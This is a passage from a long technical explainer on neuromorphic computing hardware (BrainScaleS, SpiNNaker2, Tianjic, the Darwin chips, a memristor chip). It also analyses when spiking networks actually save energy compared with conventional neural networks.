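C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I

Here C is the capacitance, or how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt. E is the resting voltage, g is how easily charge leaks away, and I is the current from the synapses. The left side is C times the rate at which V changes. The equation describes the same leaky integrate-and-fire neuron as before, but in continuous time instead of steps.

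The ratio C/g determines how long the neuron takes to return towards rest after an input. A nerve cell might have a capacitance of 100 picofarads and a leak of 10 nanosiemens, which gives 10 milliseconds. Capacitors take up a lot of space on a chip, so designers keep them small. With 2 picofarads and a leak of 200 nanosiemens, the ratio is 10 microseconds, so the circuit goes through the same changes a thousand times faster. Slowing it to biological speed would require a much larger capacitor or currents so weak that they are hard to control.

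The first BrainScaleS ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than biology, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications*. At the top speed, it simulated nearly three hours of neural activity in one second. The FACETS planners had hoped for ten times that speed. The Heidelberg engineers left the silicon wafer whole instead of cutting it into separate chips. One wafer has up to 180,000 neurons and 40 million synapses, or about 220 synapses per neuron. Users can combine circuits into neurons with up to 14,000 synapses, but then a wafer holds fewer than 3,000 neurons.

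*A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes BrainScaleS-2, a single chip with 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses. It runs about a thousand times faster than biological neurons. Only the neurons and synapses are analog, and spikes travel as digital messages.

The small number of neurons reflects a basic limit of analog designs. A TrueNorth core uses one circuit for 256 neurons in turn, and a SpiNNaker core does much the same in software. An analog circuit works continuously and holds one neuron's state as a voltage, so neurons can't share it, and a larger network needs more circuits. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) presents a design for linking at least 120 chips, which would have 61,440 neurons, fewer than half as many as one SpiNNaker2 chip can simulate. The links also have to be fast, because a delay of one millisecond in the brain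 corresponds to one microsecond on the chip. Researchers were still working on how to link chips in September 2026, when *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) discussed building larger systems from several small chips in one package.

### The plasticity processor

The first BrainScaleS had one learning rule built into its circuits, spike-timing-dependent plasticity. This rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) calls this rule's inflexible implementation the system's main shortcoming and says its designers had seen the problem from the beginning.

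BrainScaleS-2 therefore has two small digital processors beside its analog circuits. Learning takes place in four steps:

1. A circuit in each synapse measures how closely the sender's and receiver's spikes follow one another, and stores the result as a voltage.
2. Converters turn these voltages into numbers, a whole row at a time.
3. A program on the processor combines them with other information, such as firing rates or a reward, and decides how much each weight should change.
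4. The processor writes the new weights into the synapses' memory.

Spilger (2024) explains in *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware* that the neurons keep running throughout. They run so fast that the processor in an early prototype, at 100 MHz, had only 100 clock cycles for each millisecond of biological time, far too few to examine every spike at every synapse. So the analog circuits do this in parallel, and the processor only has to read their measurements from time to time. An outside computer would be slower still, because all the measurements and weights would have to cross the link to it.

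### Mismatch and calibration

The processors also deal with device mismatch, the small differences between transistors that caused problems in the first silicon retina. These differences seldom matter in a digital circuit, because a slightly high voltage still counts as a 1, but they change the result in an analog circuit.

The neuron from earlier, with a = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.3, fires every four steps. If mismatch raises the threshold by 10%, it fires every five steps, so its rate falls by a fifth. With a weaker input of 0.105, V approaches 1.05, so the normal neuron fires occasionally but the mismatched one, whose threshold is 1.1, never does.

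Operators correct this by calibration. They apply a known input to a circuit, measure its response, adjust its settings and repeat until it behaves as intended. They have to do this for every neuron's threshold, leak and other properties on every chip, because each chip has its own pattern of errors. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* envisages the chip's embedded processors doing the calibration. Some error remains because the settings have limited precision and the circuits change with temperature. Weights tuned on one chip may therefore work less well on another.

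### Which models suit which machine

SpiNNaker's flexibility requires extra energy. A SpiNNaker2 core with 1,024 neurons can process up to 12 million synaptic events a second, or one every 25 clock cycles. The whole chip can process about 1.8 billion a second. It drew 1.25 watts with all its cores busy on a standard test program. If a spiking network draws about the same, each event takes roughly 0.7 billionths of a joule, about 30 times TrueNorth's figure. BrainScaleS doesn't use energy on instructions to update its neurons, because a capacitor charges and leaks without them. But its processors, converters and digital links still use power, so its advantage for a whole experiment depends on how much work they do.

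SpiNNaker suits large networks that have to keep pace with the outside world, or that need a kind of neuron nobody has built as a circuit. For example, *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* reports simulating a patch of cortex with irregular connections at biological speed. That network would be far too large for a BrainScaleS-2 chip.

BrainScaleS suits small networks that change slowly. In *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019), the network learns by rewiring itself, as brains do when they lose weak connections and form new ones. Each synapse circuit responds only to spikes from a particular sender, so the processor can remove a weak synapse and give its circuit to another sender. BrainScaleS-2 simulates a day of such changes in about a minute and a half, while SpiNNaker, running in real time, takes a day. This thousandfold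 speedup is less useful for controlling a robot, whose body and surroundings move in real time.

### The hardware after the Human Brain Project

When the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, it left behind EBRAINS, an online service that gives researchers access to brain data, software and computers. EBRAINS took over remote access to SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. A later European grant for EBRAINS helped fund the work on SpiNNaker2 that Scholze and colleagues published in July 2026.

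SpiNNcloud, a company spun off from TU Dresden in 2021, sells systems built from the SpiNNaker2 chip. The largest is in Dresden and went into operation in April 2025, according to EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action*. Sandia Labs' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* describes another, NERL Braunfels, which has 1,152 chips. Sandia's Hala Point also has 1,152 chips, but over six times as many neurons.

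The table below lists these and three later systems. The information on Leipzig comes from *Inspired by the brain* (Grimm, 2025) and a company announcement on Silicon Saxony, a regional industry site. The information on San Antonio comes from SpiNNcloud's own announcement, and the size of the newest system comes from *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026). The neuron counts assume 1,000 neurons per core, which matches the official figures for Sandia and San Antonio.

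| Place | Date | Cores | Neurons, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU Dresden | In operation April 2025 | About 5.3 million | 5.3 billion |
| Sandia (NERL Braunfels) | Delivered March 2025 | 175,000 | 175 million |
| Leipzig University | In operation October 2025 | About 650,000 | 650 million |
| University of Texas at San Antonio | Announced November 2025 | About 393,000, inferred | 393 million |
| Jülich Supercomputing Centre (JUBIS) | Installed October 2026 | 656,640 | 657 million |

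In its announcement for Leipzig, the company claims 10.5 billion neurons, about 16 times as many as the chip's specifications imply. Even the lower numbers are capacities, and no one is known to have run networks that large. In July 2026, Scholze and colleagues wrote that the software for using the Dresden machine at large scale was still in development. Their software for spiking networks also could not yet use external memory, so each core had to fit everything into 128 KB. At 16 bits per synapse, 1,000 neurons on a core would have room for about 65 synapses each, even if the program took no space. Networks that use the same weights in many places can have more connections.

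SpiNNcloud's best-known efficiency claim, that its systems are 18 times more energy-efficient than current GPUs, also needs qualification. Its chief executive, Hector Gonzalez, makes the claim on Silicon Saxony, and Sandia Lab News' *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* repeats it without a source. It probably comes from an experiment that Scholze and colleagues cite, in which a small language model used 65 millijoules per inference on SpiNNaker2 and 1,190 on an A100. Both machines processed one input at a time, which is an inefficient way to use a GPU, and SpiNNaker2 took eight times as long. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, was also not a current GPU.

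On October 28, 2026, the company announced that it had changed its name to Sparxity (Sparxity, 2026), and it now describes its business as sparse computing. *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has made more than 70,000 chips of three designs and installed 12 racks. It is developing chips for AI models that use only a small part of their network for each task, and hopes to run very sparse models up to 44 times faster. Its current systems do a good deal of scientific computing, including heat-flow simulations at Sandia that are unrelated to the brain.

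## Chinese neuromorphic chips from Tianjic to Darwin

SpiNNaker2's designers added circuits for conventional networks to a machine meant for spiking ones. Luping Shi's team at Tsinghua University in Beijing made combining the two its main goal, and its Tianjic chip appeared on the cover of *Nature* in August 2019. A group at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou builds spiking chips called Darwin. In 2025 the group connected 960 of them into a machine that it compares to a monkey's brain.

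### How a Tianjic core switches modes

Tianjic has 156 cores with 256 neurons each, or about 40,000 in total. *End-to-End Implementation of Various Hybrid Neural Networks on a Cross-Paradigm Neuromorphic Chip* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes four main parts in each core, three of them named after parts of a nerve cell. The axon collects inputs, the dendrite applies the weights and adds up the results, the soma turns the sum into an output, and the router sends the output to other cores.

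Spiking and conventional networks both need weighted sums, so they can share the dendrite and its memory for weights. Only the axon and the soma have to work differently. In conventional mode, the axon stores incoming numbers, and the soma looks up the output for each sum in a table. In spiking mode, the axon stores which inputs recently spiked. The soma adds the weighted sum to the neuron's state V, applies the leak and compares V with the threshold.

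Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 5 and −3. In conventional mode, inputs of 4 and 2 give 4 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 14, and if the table leaves positive numbers unchanged, the neuron sends 14. In spiking mode, one spike on each input adds 5 − 3 = 2 to V. With a threshold of 6 and no leak, the neuron fires after three such steps. A spike counts as 1, so the core can save energy by skipping the multiplication, according to the review *An overview of brain-like computing*.

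Programmers can set the axon and the soma separately, so a core can also take in numbers and send out spikes, or the reverse. To turn a number into spikes, the core stores it as V and compares it with a new random threshold at each step. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 255, a value of 180 produces a spike at about 70% of steps. To turn spikes into a number, the core can add up the spikes that arrive over some period.

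Another review, *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems*, reports that the extra circuitry for this flexibility takes up only 3% of the chip's area and that Tianjic, like TrueNorth, has no on-chip learning. The review's figure of 10 million synapses is the number of connections the chip would have if every neuron used all 256 of its core's inputs. But a core has only about 22 KB of memory, so the whole chip has room for at most 3.5 million separate 8-bit weights.

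Lei Deng, a lead author on the *Nature* paper, gives three reasons against putting a spiking chip and a conventional chip side by side in UC Santa Barbara's *Combined Intelligence* (2019). The designer would have to fix the proportion of the two in advance, extra circuits would have to convert signals between them, and programmers would have to use two languages.

### The self-driving bicycle

Shi's team demonstrated Tianjic by having it steer a riderless electric bicycle. John Timmer's 2019 Ars Technica article, reproduced by MacSurfer, lists five networks on the chip. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, detected objects, and a second network tracked the person the bicycle was following. A third kept the bicycle balanced. The other two were spiking networks, one for recognising voice commands and one for coordinating everything else.

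A later version had four networks and left the tracking to the convolutional one. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A hybrid and scalable brain-inspired robotic platform*, measured what each of them used:

| Job | Type of network | Cores | Power (milliwatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the person and obstacles in camera images | Conventional | 108 | 198.2 |
| Balancing and steering | Conventional | 4 | 7.1 |
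| Recognising voice commands | Spiking | 13 | 23.3 |
| Choosing what to do next | Spiking | 5 | 8.8 |

The bicycle followed a running person, steered around obstacles and kept its balance on grass, stone, carpet and speed bumps. It recognised six voice commands, such as "left", "speed up" and "follow me", and the voice network was right 90.5% of the time. The computing system drew less than 0.4 watts. A second chip, a programmable circuit called an FPGA, read the sensors, prepared their data and produced the motor instructions.

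This is good evidence that networks of different kinds can share one small chip and control a moving machine in real time. It is weaker evidence for the value of spikes, because the two conventional networks used 112 of the 130 active cores and 86% of the networks' total power.

The team also compared Tianjic with an Nvidia Titan Xp GPU. Timmer reports that Tianjic was 1.6 to 100 times faster and did 12 to more than 10,000 times as much work per watt, depending on the network. The largest ratio was for a spiking network, the kind of program least suited to a GPU.

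### Was Tianjic a step towards general intelligence?

The *Nature* paper's title begins "Towards artificial general intelligence", and Tsinghua University's *Professor Luping Shi's team published a cover paper in Nature* describes the bicycle as a platform for developing such intelligence. Deng's argument is more modest. He considers conventional networks very successful now and brain-like ones the future, but admits that too many details of the brain are still unclear. Until researchers know more, he thinks combining the two is a promising path, which requires hardware that can run both.

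Journalists who otherwise admired the chip did not accept the larger claim. TechNode (2019) called it "probably overblown", and MIT Technology Review called it "a bit bold". Timmer explained that running several algorithms at once is a long way from what a brain does, because even a single task, such as deciding where to focus attention, depends on recent history, emotions, short-term memory and biases from millions of years of evolution.

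The details of the 2020 version support the critics. The researchers gave the bicycle six possible states, such as following a person or turning, and nine kinds of event that could switch it between states. When it saw an obstacle while following someone, it made a forced turn and ignored everything else until the turn was complete. The network learned these rules from labelled examples and could learn new ones the same way, but the researchers still had to define the states.

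Combining the two kinds of network did not require a special chip either. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers still mostly studied hybrid networks on ordinary processors and GPUs.

Deng said the first chip optimised "function, not performance", and that the team planned to wire hundreds of improved chips together. Its successor, TianjicX, has 160 cores with 128 KB of memory each, according to *Fine spatial-temporal density mapping with optimized approaches for many-core system*. That is about six times Tianjic's memory.

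### The Darwin chips

The first Darwin chip was a coprocessor designed to run spiking networks alongside an ordinary processor. Darwin 2 followed in 2019. Zhejiang University's *‘Darwin NPU 2’ developed to process information faster* (2019) describes a chip with 576 cores of 256 neurons each, almost 150,000 in total, intended mainly for smart connected devices.

Darwin3, which first ran in December 2022, has about 16 times as many neurons as Darwin2. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a grid of 576 nodes. One node manages the chip, and each of the other 575 has circuits that update up to 4,096 neurons in turn, for a total of up to 2.36 million.

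As on Loihi 2, a neuron on Darwin3 is a short program, but the instructions are more specialised. One updates V using the terms the programmer selects, such as the input current or the leak. Another checks whether V has reached the threshold and, if it has, sends a spike and resets V. Apart from loading and storing data, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs only these two instructions, and basic spike-timing-dependent plasticity needs only four. The programs that Ma and colleagues tested were 2.2 to 28.3 times shorter than their equivalents on other programmable neuromorphic chips.

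Darwin3 also saves memory by compressing the list of synapses. Normally, a core stores the receiving neuron's number and a weight for every synapse. If a sender connects to neurons 100 to 199, Darwin3 can store just the first number, the count and the weights. If the sender connects to all 4,096 neurons in the core, Darwin3 can omit the numbers. It can also store a weight shared by many synapses only once. For typical image networks, Ma and colleagues calculate that chips without such compression need 6.8 to 200.8 times as much memory for weights. A network with irregular connections and a different weight for every synapse would gain much less.

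Unlike Tianjic, Darwin3 can learn on the chip. Ma and colleagues used it to train a small network on an easy task, recognising handwritten digits, with a version of spike-timing-dependent plasticity that also depends on rewards for correct answers. The network reached 96.0% accuracy. A different network, which had learned the same task elsewhere as a conventional network, reached 99.1% on Darwin3.

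The researchers measured 5.47 trillionths of a joule per synaptic operation, about a quarter of TrueNorth's figure. The two numbers probably do not cover the same things. Ma and colleagues split the chip's power into four parts:

P = P_idle + P_base + n P_neuron + s E_synapse

The first two are the chip's power with nothing loaded and the extra power used when its cores are switched on. The third is the power used to update n neurons, and the last is the energy of one synaptic operation times the number of operations per second, s. If 5.47 is the value of E_synapse alone, as the formula suggests, it leaves out the other three parts. TrueNorth's figure appears to include the whole chip's power.

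### A maze with 2.35 million neurons

Ma and colleagues filled nearly the whole Darwin3 chip with a network that solves mazes. A neuron represents each square of the maze. Neurons for open squares pass spikes to their neighbours, and neurons for walls block them. As the spikes spread, the learning rule strengthens the synapses they cross, and these synapses then mark the path through the maze. The largest maze had 1,534 squares on each side and needed 2.35 million neurons. The chip solved it in 22 seconds on 1.8 watts.

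A 205-watt Intel server processor was faster on small mazes, slower on those with 500 or more squares a side, and failed at 900. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the processor took 83 milliseconds for a maze with only 3,969 squares. At 3 billion clock cycles a second, that is about 63,000 cycles per square, while a standard search needs only to visit each square once and do a little arithmetic. The researchers attributed the slow times to the many recursive operations in the server's program. A better program would probably have solved even the largest maze in well under a second.

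In the other large test, five image networks with about a million neurons in total voted on what each picture contained. This raised accuracy from 92.98% with one network to 93.48% with all five. Both tests show that the chip can run networks of this size, but neither task needed so many neurons.

### From Darwin Mouse to Darwin Monkey

Zhejiang University has built two large machines from its chips with Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in the same province. The first was Darwin Mouse, in September 2020. Its size comes from EHangzhou's *World's largest brain-like computer developed in Zhejiang* (2020) and its power from CnTechPost (2020). Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong after the Monkey King of Chinese legend, followed in August 2025. Its figures come from insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), which relays a report by the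 Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Intel's Hala Point is included for comparison.

| | Darwin Mouse | Darwin Monkey | Hala Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 792 Darwin 2 | 960 Darwin3 | 1,152 Loihi 2 |
| Neurons | 120 million | Over 2 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Synapses | Nearly 100 billion | Over 100 billion | 128 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | About 800 | About 50 | About 110 |
| Power | 350–500 watts | About 2,000 watts | Up to 2,600 watts |

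The neuron and power figures for Darwin Monkey are believable. At 2.36 million neurons per chip, 960 chips have room for 2.26 billion, and 2,000 watts is about 2.1 watts per chip, close to the 1.8 watts in the maze test. The SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden already had more than twice Darwin Monkey's nominal capacity, so Live Science's headline, *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*, may be wrong.

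There is much less evidence about what the two machines can do. The researchers tested Darwin Mouse by having it control robots in a simulated rescue. They claim Darwin Monkey is the first brain-like computer to combine "advanced thinking abilities" with vision, hearing, language and learning. TechBriefly (2025) reports that, according to the university, Darwin Monkey has generated content and done logical reasoning and mathematics.

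These announcements are much harder to assess than the measurements for the Darwin3 chip. "Logical reasoning" could mean anything from simple puzzles to research problems. To judge the claim, one would need to know which model ran, how large it was, how much of the work the Darwin chips did, and how its score compared with the same model's score on a GPU. One would also need to know its speed and energy use to tell whether the hardware offered any advantage.

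### Why the macaque comparison says little

The comparison of Darwin Monkey with a macaque, which Live Science repeats, is based on size, mainly the number of neurons. Darwin Monkey has far fewer synapses than a macaque, just as Hala Point has far fewer than an owl. Even to match the ratio of synapses to neurons in mice and rats, it would need about 200 times as many synapses as it has. It has 17 times as many neurons as Darwin Mouse but hardly any more synapses.

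Even a machine with enough synapses would need the right connections and weights, which a macaque gets from evolution, growth and experience. The maze network, for example, uses more than two million neurons but can only find a path. Spread over all 960 chips, the same program could handle a maze with about 47,500 squares on each side, but it would be no closer to a monkey's abilities.

Live Science also reports that the researchers hope neuroscientists will use the machine for simulations, and that it will be a step toward artificial general intelligence. The first hope is more realistic, since simulating a brain circuit takes many neurons whether or not the simulation shows any intelligence.

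### The Peking University memristor chip

A very different chip, which Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented in *Science* in July 2026, stores its weights in phase-change memristors. These are tiny pieces of material whose electrical resistance changes when a pulse of heat makes their structure more or less orderly. If a memristor has conductance g (the inverse of its resistance), a voltage v produces a current of g × v. When several memristors share an output wire, their currents add up to a sum of the voltages weighted by the conductances. The chip therefore computes where it stores its data, which makes it neuromorphic at least in a broad sense.

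Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* that the chip reconstructs the folded surface of a brain in less than half a second, which the team says is 50 to 478 times faster than systems using Nvidia's A100. If the chip took half a second, the GPU systems would take between 25 seconds and about four minutes. The team proposes using the chip during brain surgery, where its speed could be valuable, and in early screening for Alzheimer's disease.

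*China unveils memristor chip for real-time neural dynamics* (Yu, 2026) likewise describes hardware for modelling brains in real time. So the ratio applies to a specialised job in brain modelling, and doesn't measure how the chip would compare with an A100 at training a language model or answering questions with one.

### Who builds the chips, and where

Universities lead all three projects, unlike TrueNorth and Loihi, but the state and companies are also involved. The Darwin3 paper acknowledges funding from China's national research and development plan, the National Natural Science Foundation, Zhejiang province and Zhejiang Lab. According to Asia Business Outlook, the provincial government, Alibaba and Zhejiang University support the lab. This may be why TechBriefly names Alibaba as a co-developer of Darwin3, although the paper lists no Alibaba affiliation. Huawei's role in Darwin 2 is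 better documented, since Zhejiang University says the company's research institute took part. Tsinghua lists a company, Beijing Lynxi Technologies, among its partners on Tianjic.

All of these chips use fairly old manufacturing processes: 55 nm for Darwin 2, 40 nm for the Peking University chip, 28 nm for Tianjic and TianjicX, and 22 nm for Darwin3. This might matter to China. In 2019 MIT Technology Review wrote that the country still could not make the most advanced chips, but that its researchers could make specialised AI chips as well as anyone.

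The researchers give other reasons for their designs. Ma and colleagues wanted more flexible neurons, more synapses in the same memory and better on-chip learning, while Shi's team wanted to combine two kinds of network. Darwin3 uses a process from GlobalFoundries, an American company, and TianjicX uses one from UMC in Taiwan, so an old process does not imply a Chinese factory. EHangzhou calls the chips in Darwin Mouse "domestically designed", which does not specify where they were made.

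Chips made with older processes also take up more silicon. Darwin3 has more than twice as many neurons as Intel's Loihi 2, but Ma and colleagues list its area as 359 square millimetres, compared with 31 for Loihi 2. Darwin3 therefore uses about five times as much silicon per neuron.

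## When computing with spikes saves energy

Makers of spiking chips usually quote the energy of one synaptic operation in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The energy of a whole task also depends on how many operations the network needs, and a spiking network may use the same connection many times to do what a conventional network does in one pass.

### The break-even point

Take a layer in which every input connects to every output. A conventional network does one multiply-accumulate for each connection. A spiking network runs for T time steps, and at each step only a fraction d of the inputs, the activation density, send a spike. Each connection therefore performs d × T synaptic operations on average. If one synaptic operation uses E_syn and one multiply-accumulate uses E_MAC, the spiking layer saves energy when

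d × T × E_syn < E_MAC

The product d × T is the average number of spikes a connection carries per inference (one run of the network on one input).

With on/off spikes, a synaptic operation is just an addition. The most common estimate is 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 4.6 for a multiply-accumulate, so the number of spikes per connection, d × T, has to stay below 5.1 to save energy. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million connections, and the conventional version uses 4.6 microjoules. With 4 time steps and a density of 10%, each connection carries 0.4 spikes and the spiking version uses 0.36 microjoules, about 13 times less. With 32 steps and a density of 20%, each connection carries 6.4 spikes and the spiking version uses 5.8 microjoules, a quarter more than the conventional one. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical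 Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) treats the first pair of values as typical of well-known spiking networks and the second as typical of those built for high accuracy.

Conventional networks also produce many zeros, because the usual output function turns every negative sum into zero. Hardware that skips these zeros does fewer multiply-accumulates. If 80% of the outputs are zero, the limit on d × T falls from 5.1 to about 1.

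Loihi 2's graded spikes make each synaptic operation a multiply-accumulate, so the chip saves arithmetic only when units are silent. A conventional chip that skips zeros saves the same arithmetic.

### Why the usual estimate misleads

The figures of 0.9 and 4.6 picojoules go back to Mark Horowitz's 2014 conference paper *Computing's Energy Problem*, which papers on spiking networks, such as *Sustainable AI* (2025), still cite. *Attacking the Spike* (2022), a study of the security of spiking networks, uses them in a typical way. It counts the operations in five spiking networks, applies the two figures, and concludes that conventional networks use 1.78 to 12.61 times as much energy. It acknowledges that this estimate leaves out data movement and chip design, but calls it pessimistic because other researchers have reported larger savings on real neuromorphic chips.

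The figures are for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic on a 45 nm manufacturing process. Networks on small devices often use whole numbers of 8 bits or fewer, which are much cheaper to multiply. For a 22 nm process, Yan and colleagues put an addition at only 0.054 picojoules, about 6% of Horowitz's figure. The cheaper the arithmetic, the more the costs that the estimate leaves out matter:

- **Memory access.** A core has to read a weight each time a spike reaches it, so it may read the same weight several times per inference. Reading 64 bits from external memory takes about 1,300 picojoules, as much as 1,400 additions at the old figure. Keeping the weights on the chip makes each read far cheaper, but not free.
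- **Neuron state.** At every step, the core reads each neuron's V, updates it and writes it back, even if no spike has arrived. An ordinary conventional unit has no state to keep.
- **Routing.** Based on measurements of the first Loihi, Yan and colleagues assume 3 picojoules to move a spike and its address to the next core, or 55 times the energy of their addition. They assume only 0.25 picojoules per bit for a steady stream of ordinary numbers, which need no separate addresses.
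- **Idle power.** Memory and circuits draw power for as long as the chip is on, as SpiNNaker2's sleeping cores do, and more time steps keep it on for longer.

These overheads can outweigh the energy that spikes save. *Efficiency analysis of Artificial vs Spiking Neural Networks on FPGAs* reports that, in measurements of image networks on programmable chips, the spiking versions were in general clearly less efficient than their conventional equivalents. It lists idle power and memory performance among the problems designers still have to solve.

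### Stricter limits

In *Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?*, Dampfhoffer, Mesquida and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier studies for ignoring memory access or comparing spiking networks with naive conventional designs. They calculated how much energy a good conventional chip could save by reusing data and skipping zeros. By their estimate, a spiking network can compete only if the number of spikes per connection per inference stays below a limit, which ranges from 0.15 to 1.38 depending on the conventional chip. These limits are for neurons without a leak, and leaky neurons did worse. They suggest using spikes only in the layers that spike least and conventional processing in the rest.

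Yan and colleagues compared each spiking network with a conventional twin that has the same connections and can send the same range of values. Over 7 time steps, a spiking neuron can send between 0 and 7 spikes, which gives eight possible values. The twin sends the same information as a single 3-bit number. Going from 7 steps to 15 adds only one bit to the twin's message but more than doubles the maximum number of spikes.

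If 80% of the twin's outputs are zero, the spiking network breaks even at a density of 29.7% with one time step, 8.2% with three and 5.7% with five. With five steps, each connection carries 5 × 0.057 = 0.285 spikes on average. Moving these spikes takes about 0.86 picojoules, while moving the twin's three bits takes 0.75. The spiking network's additions take less than 0.02. Under these assumptions, the result depends almost entirely on the energy used to move data, and replacing multiplications with additions hardly matters.

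| Estimate | Most spikes per connection per inference |
|---|---|
| Horowitz's figures, no zeros skipped | 5.1 |
| Horowitz's figures, conventional chip skips 80% zeros | 1.0 |
| Dampfhoffer and colleagues | 0.15 to 1.38 |
| Yan and colleagues, one to five time steps | 0.25 to 0.30 |

With five time steps, the first estimate implies that a spiking network saves energy even if every neuron fires at every step. The last implies that it saves energy only if neurons fire on fewer than about one in 18 opportunities.

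Yan and colleagues then measured the activity of trained networks and put the measurements into their formulas. A network that classified small photographs with three time steps had a density of 5.5% and used about 1% less energy than its twin, but both were only about 82% accurate. With five steps, accuracy rose to about 92%, but the spiking network used 41% more energy than its twin, and with seven it used 2.2 times as much.

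These results depend heavily on the hardware. In the main calculation, moving a bit as a spike takes 12 times as much energy as moving it in a steady stream, and the spiking network uses less energy than its twin in only one of 12 versions of the photograph test. That rises to 11 versions if the ratio is 4, and to all 12 if moving a spike takes no more energy. A better code also helps. If each neuron fires at most once and the timing of its spike carries the value, the spiking network's calculated energy on the easier set of photographs is lower than the twin's in five of six cases, by up to a third.

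Lemaire, Novac and colleagues (2022) give a more favourable estimate in *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency*, where their spiking networks were 6 to 8 times more efficient than conventional ones on three kinds of data. Their method does not assume any particular chip, but Yan and colleagues' results show how much the choice of chip can matter. Yan and colleagues leave out the energy for controlling the chip, which probably favours spikes slightly.

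### How costs grow with the size of the problem

The estimates above depend on the energy of each operation, which changes with every new chip. In *A Theoretical Framework for Time, Space, and Energy Scaling of Neuromorphic Algorithms*, Aimone (2025) instead examines how time, hardware and energy grow with problem size. The analysis assumes an ideal machine in which every neuron and every connection has its own circuit.

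Such a machine has no general advantage in speed. With p processors, an ordinary parallel computer takes a time of roughly

W/p + D

where W is the total work and D is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. With enough processors, the first term becomes negligible and only D remains. The ideal neuromorphic machine also takes a time proportional to D, so it is fast for the same reason as any very parallel computer.

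Neuromorphic hardware has to hold the entire network in its circuits, so it needs a lot of them. The programs best suited to it therefore use the same circuits repeatedly, as networks with feedback connections do.

An ordinary computer uses energy for every operation and memory access in its schedule, while an ideal neuromorphic machine uses energy only for the neuron updates and spikes that actually occur. Suppose a network has a million connections and runs for 100 steps. If every connection is active at every step, there are 100 million synaptic operations and no saving. If 10% are active at each step, there are 10 million operations, and the saving stays tenfold however long the program runs. If all are active at first and the number halves at every step, the total levels off at about 2 million, so the saving is fiftyfold after 100 steps and 500-fold after 1,000.

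Aimone considers this last pattern the real opportunity. It occurs when a program settles on an answer, so that fewer and fewer parts of the problem still need to change. The ordinary layers of a conventional network, in which most units are active, are a poor fit for neuromorphic hardware. GPUs handle them well because they can apply the same instruction to many numbers at once.

Current chips fall short of the ideal, however. The proof holds only if neuron updates become rarer as spikes do, which does not happen on Loihi 2. A conventional computer can also skip inactive parts of a problem, though keeping track of them takes extra work. The theory identifies promising kinds of program but does not establish whether a particular chip will use less energy than a particular GPU.

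### What limits real chips

In *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*, Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025) measured Loihi 2 and two commercial chips, BrainChip's AKD1000 and SynSense's Speck. They found that three things can limit speed: reading weights for synaptic operations, updating neurons, and sending messages between cores.

Their model shows how the limit can shift. Suppose two successive layers have 1,000 neurons each, every neuron in the first connects to every neuron in the second, and 10% of neurons send a message at each step. If each layer occupies one core, the second core performs 100,000 synaptic operations and 1,000 neuron updates per step and receives 100 messages. If the second layer is spread over ten cores, each performs 10,000 operations and 100 updates, but each of the 100 messages now has to go to all ten cores, so there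 are 1,000 messages. Doubling the width of both layers quadruples the number of weights, and so the number of cores needed to store them, and produces eight times as many messages.

On Loihi 2, the time per step fell in proportion to the number of synaptic operations on the busiest core until it reached a minimum set by neuron updates. Heavy message traffic raised the time above both limits. This fits the formula by Timcheck and colleagues, in which the slowest activity determines the length of a step. They also sped up a program that solves optimisation problems by placing its neurons on random cores instead of filling the chip column by column.

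The total number of operations therefore doesn't reliably predict speed. Two cores that perform 5,000 operations each finish a step sooner than if one performs 1,000 and the other 9,000, because the chip has to wait for the slower core. Removing weights may not make a network faster either. When Yik and colleagues set 90% of the weights in image networks to zero, neither the AKD1000 nor Loihi 2 ran faster, and the energy savings were small. For these networks, Loihi 2's compressed format for storing weights became faster only when about 70% of the weights were zero, compared with about 20% for a fully connected audio network.

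Using more cores also draws more power, so it saves energy only if the network speeds up enough to outweigh the extra power. The researchers trained networks to send fewer messages and then carefully chose how to divide each network among cores. This made the networks up to 3.86 times faster and cut their energy use by a factor of up to 3.38, at the same accuracy. They started from configurations already tuned by hand, which suggests that some published results understate what neuromorphic chips can do.

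### NeuroBench and fair comparisons

*NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a paper with 100 authors from universities and companies, is the field's main attempt to agree on how to measure all this. It defines two tracks. The algorithm track compares networks without running them on special hardware. Its four tasks are learning new spoken words from a few examples, detecting objects with an event camera (a sensor whose pixels report changes in brightness), predicting a monkey's finger movements from its brain activity, and forecasting a chaotic series of numbers. Researchers report accuracy, memory size, the proportions of zero weights and silent units, and the number of synaptic operations. NeuroBench's free software calculates these the same way for every network.

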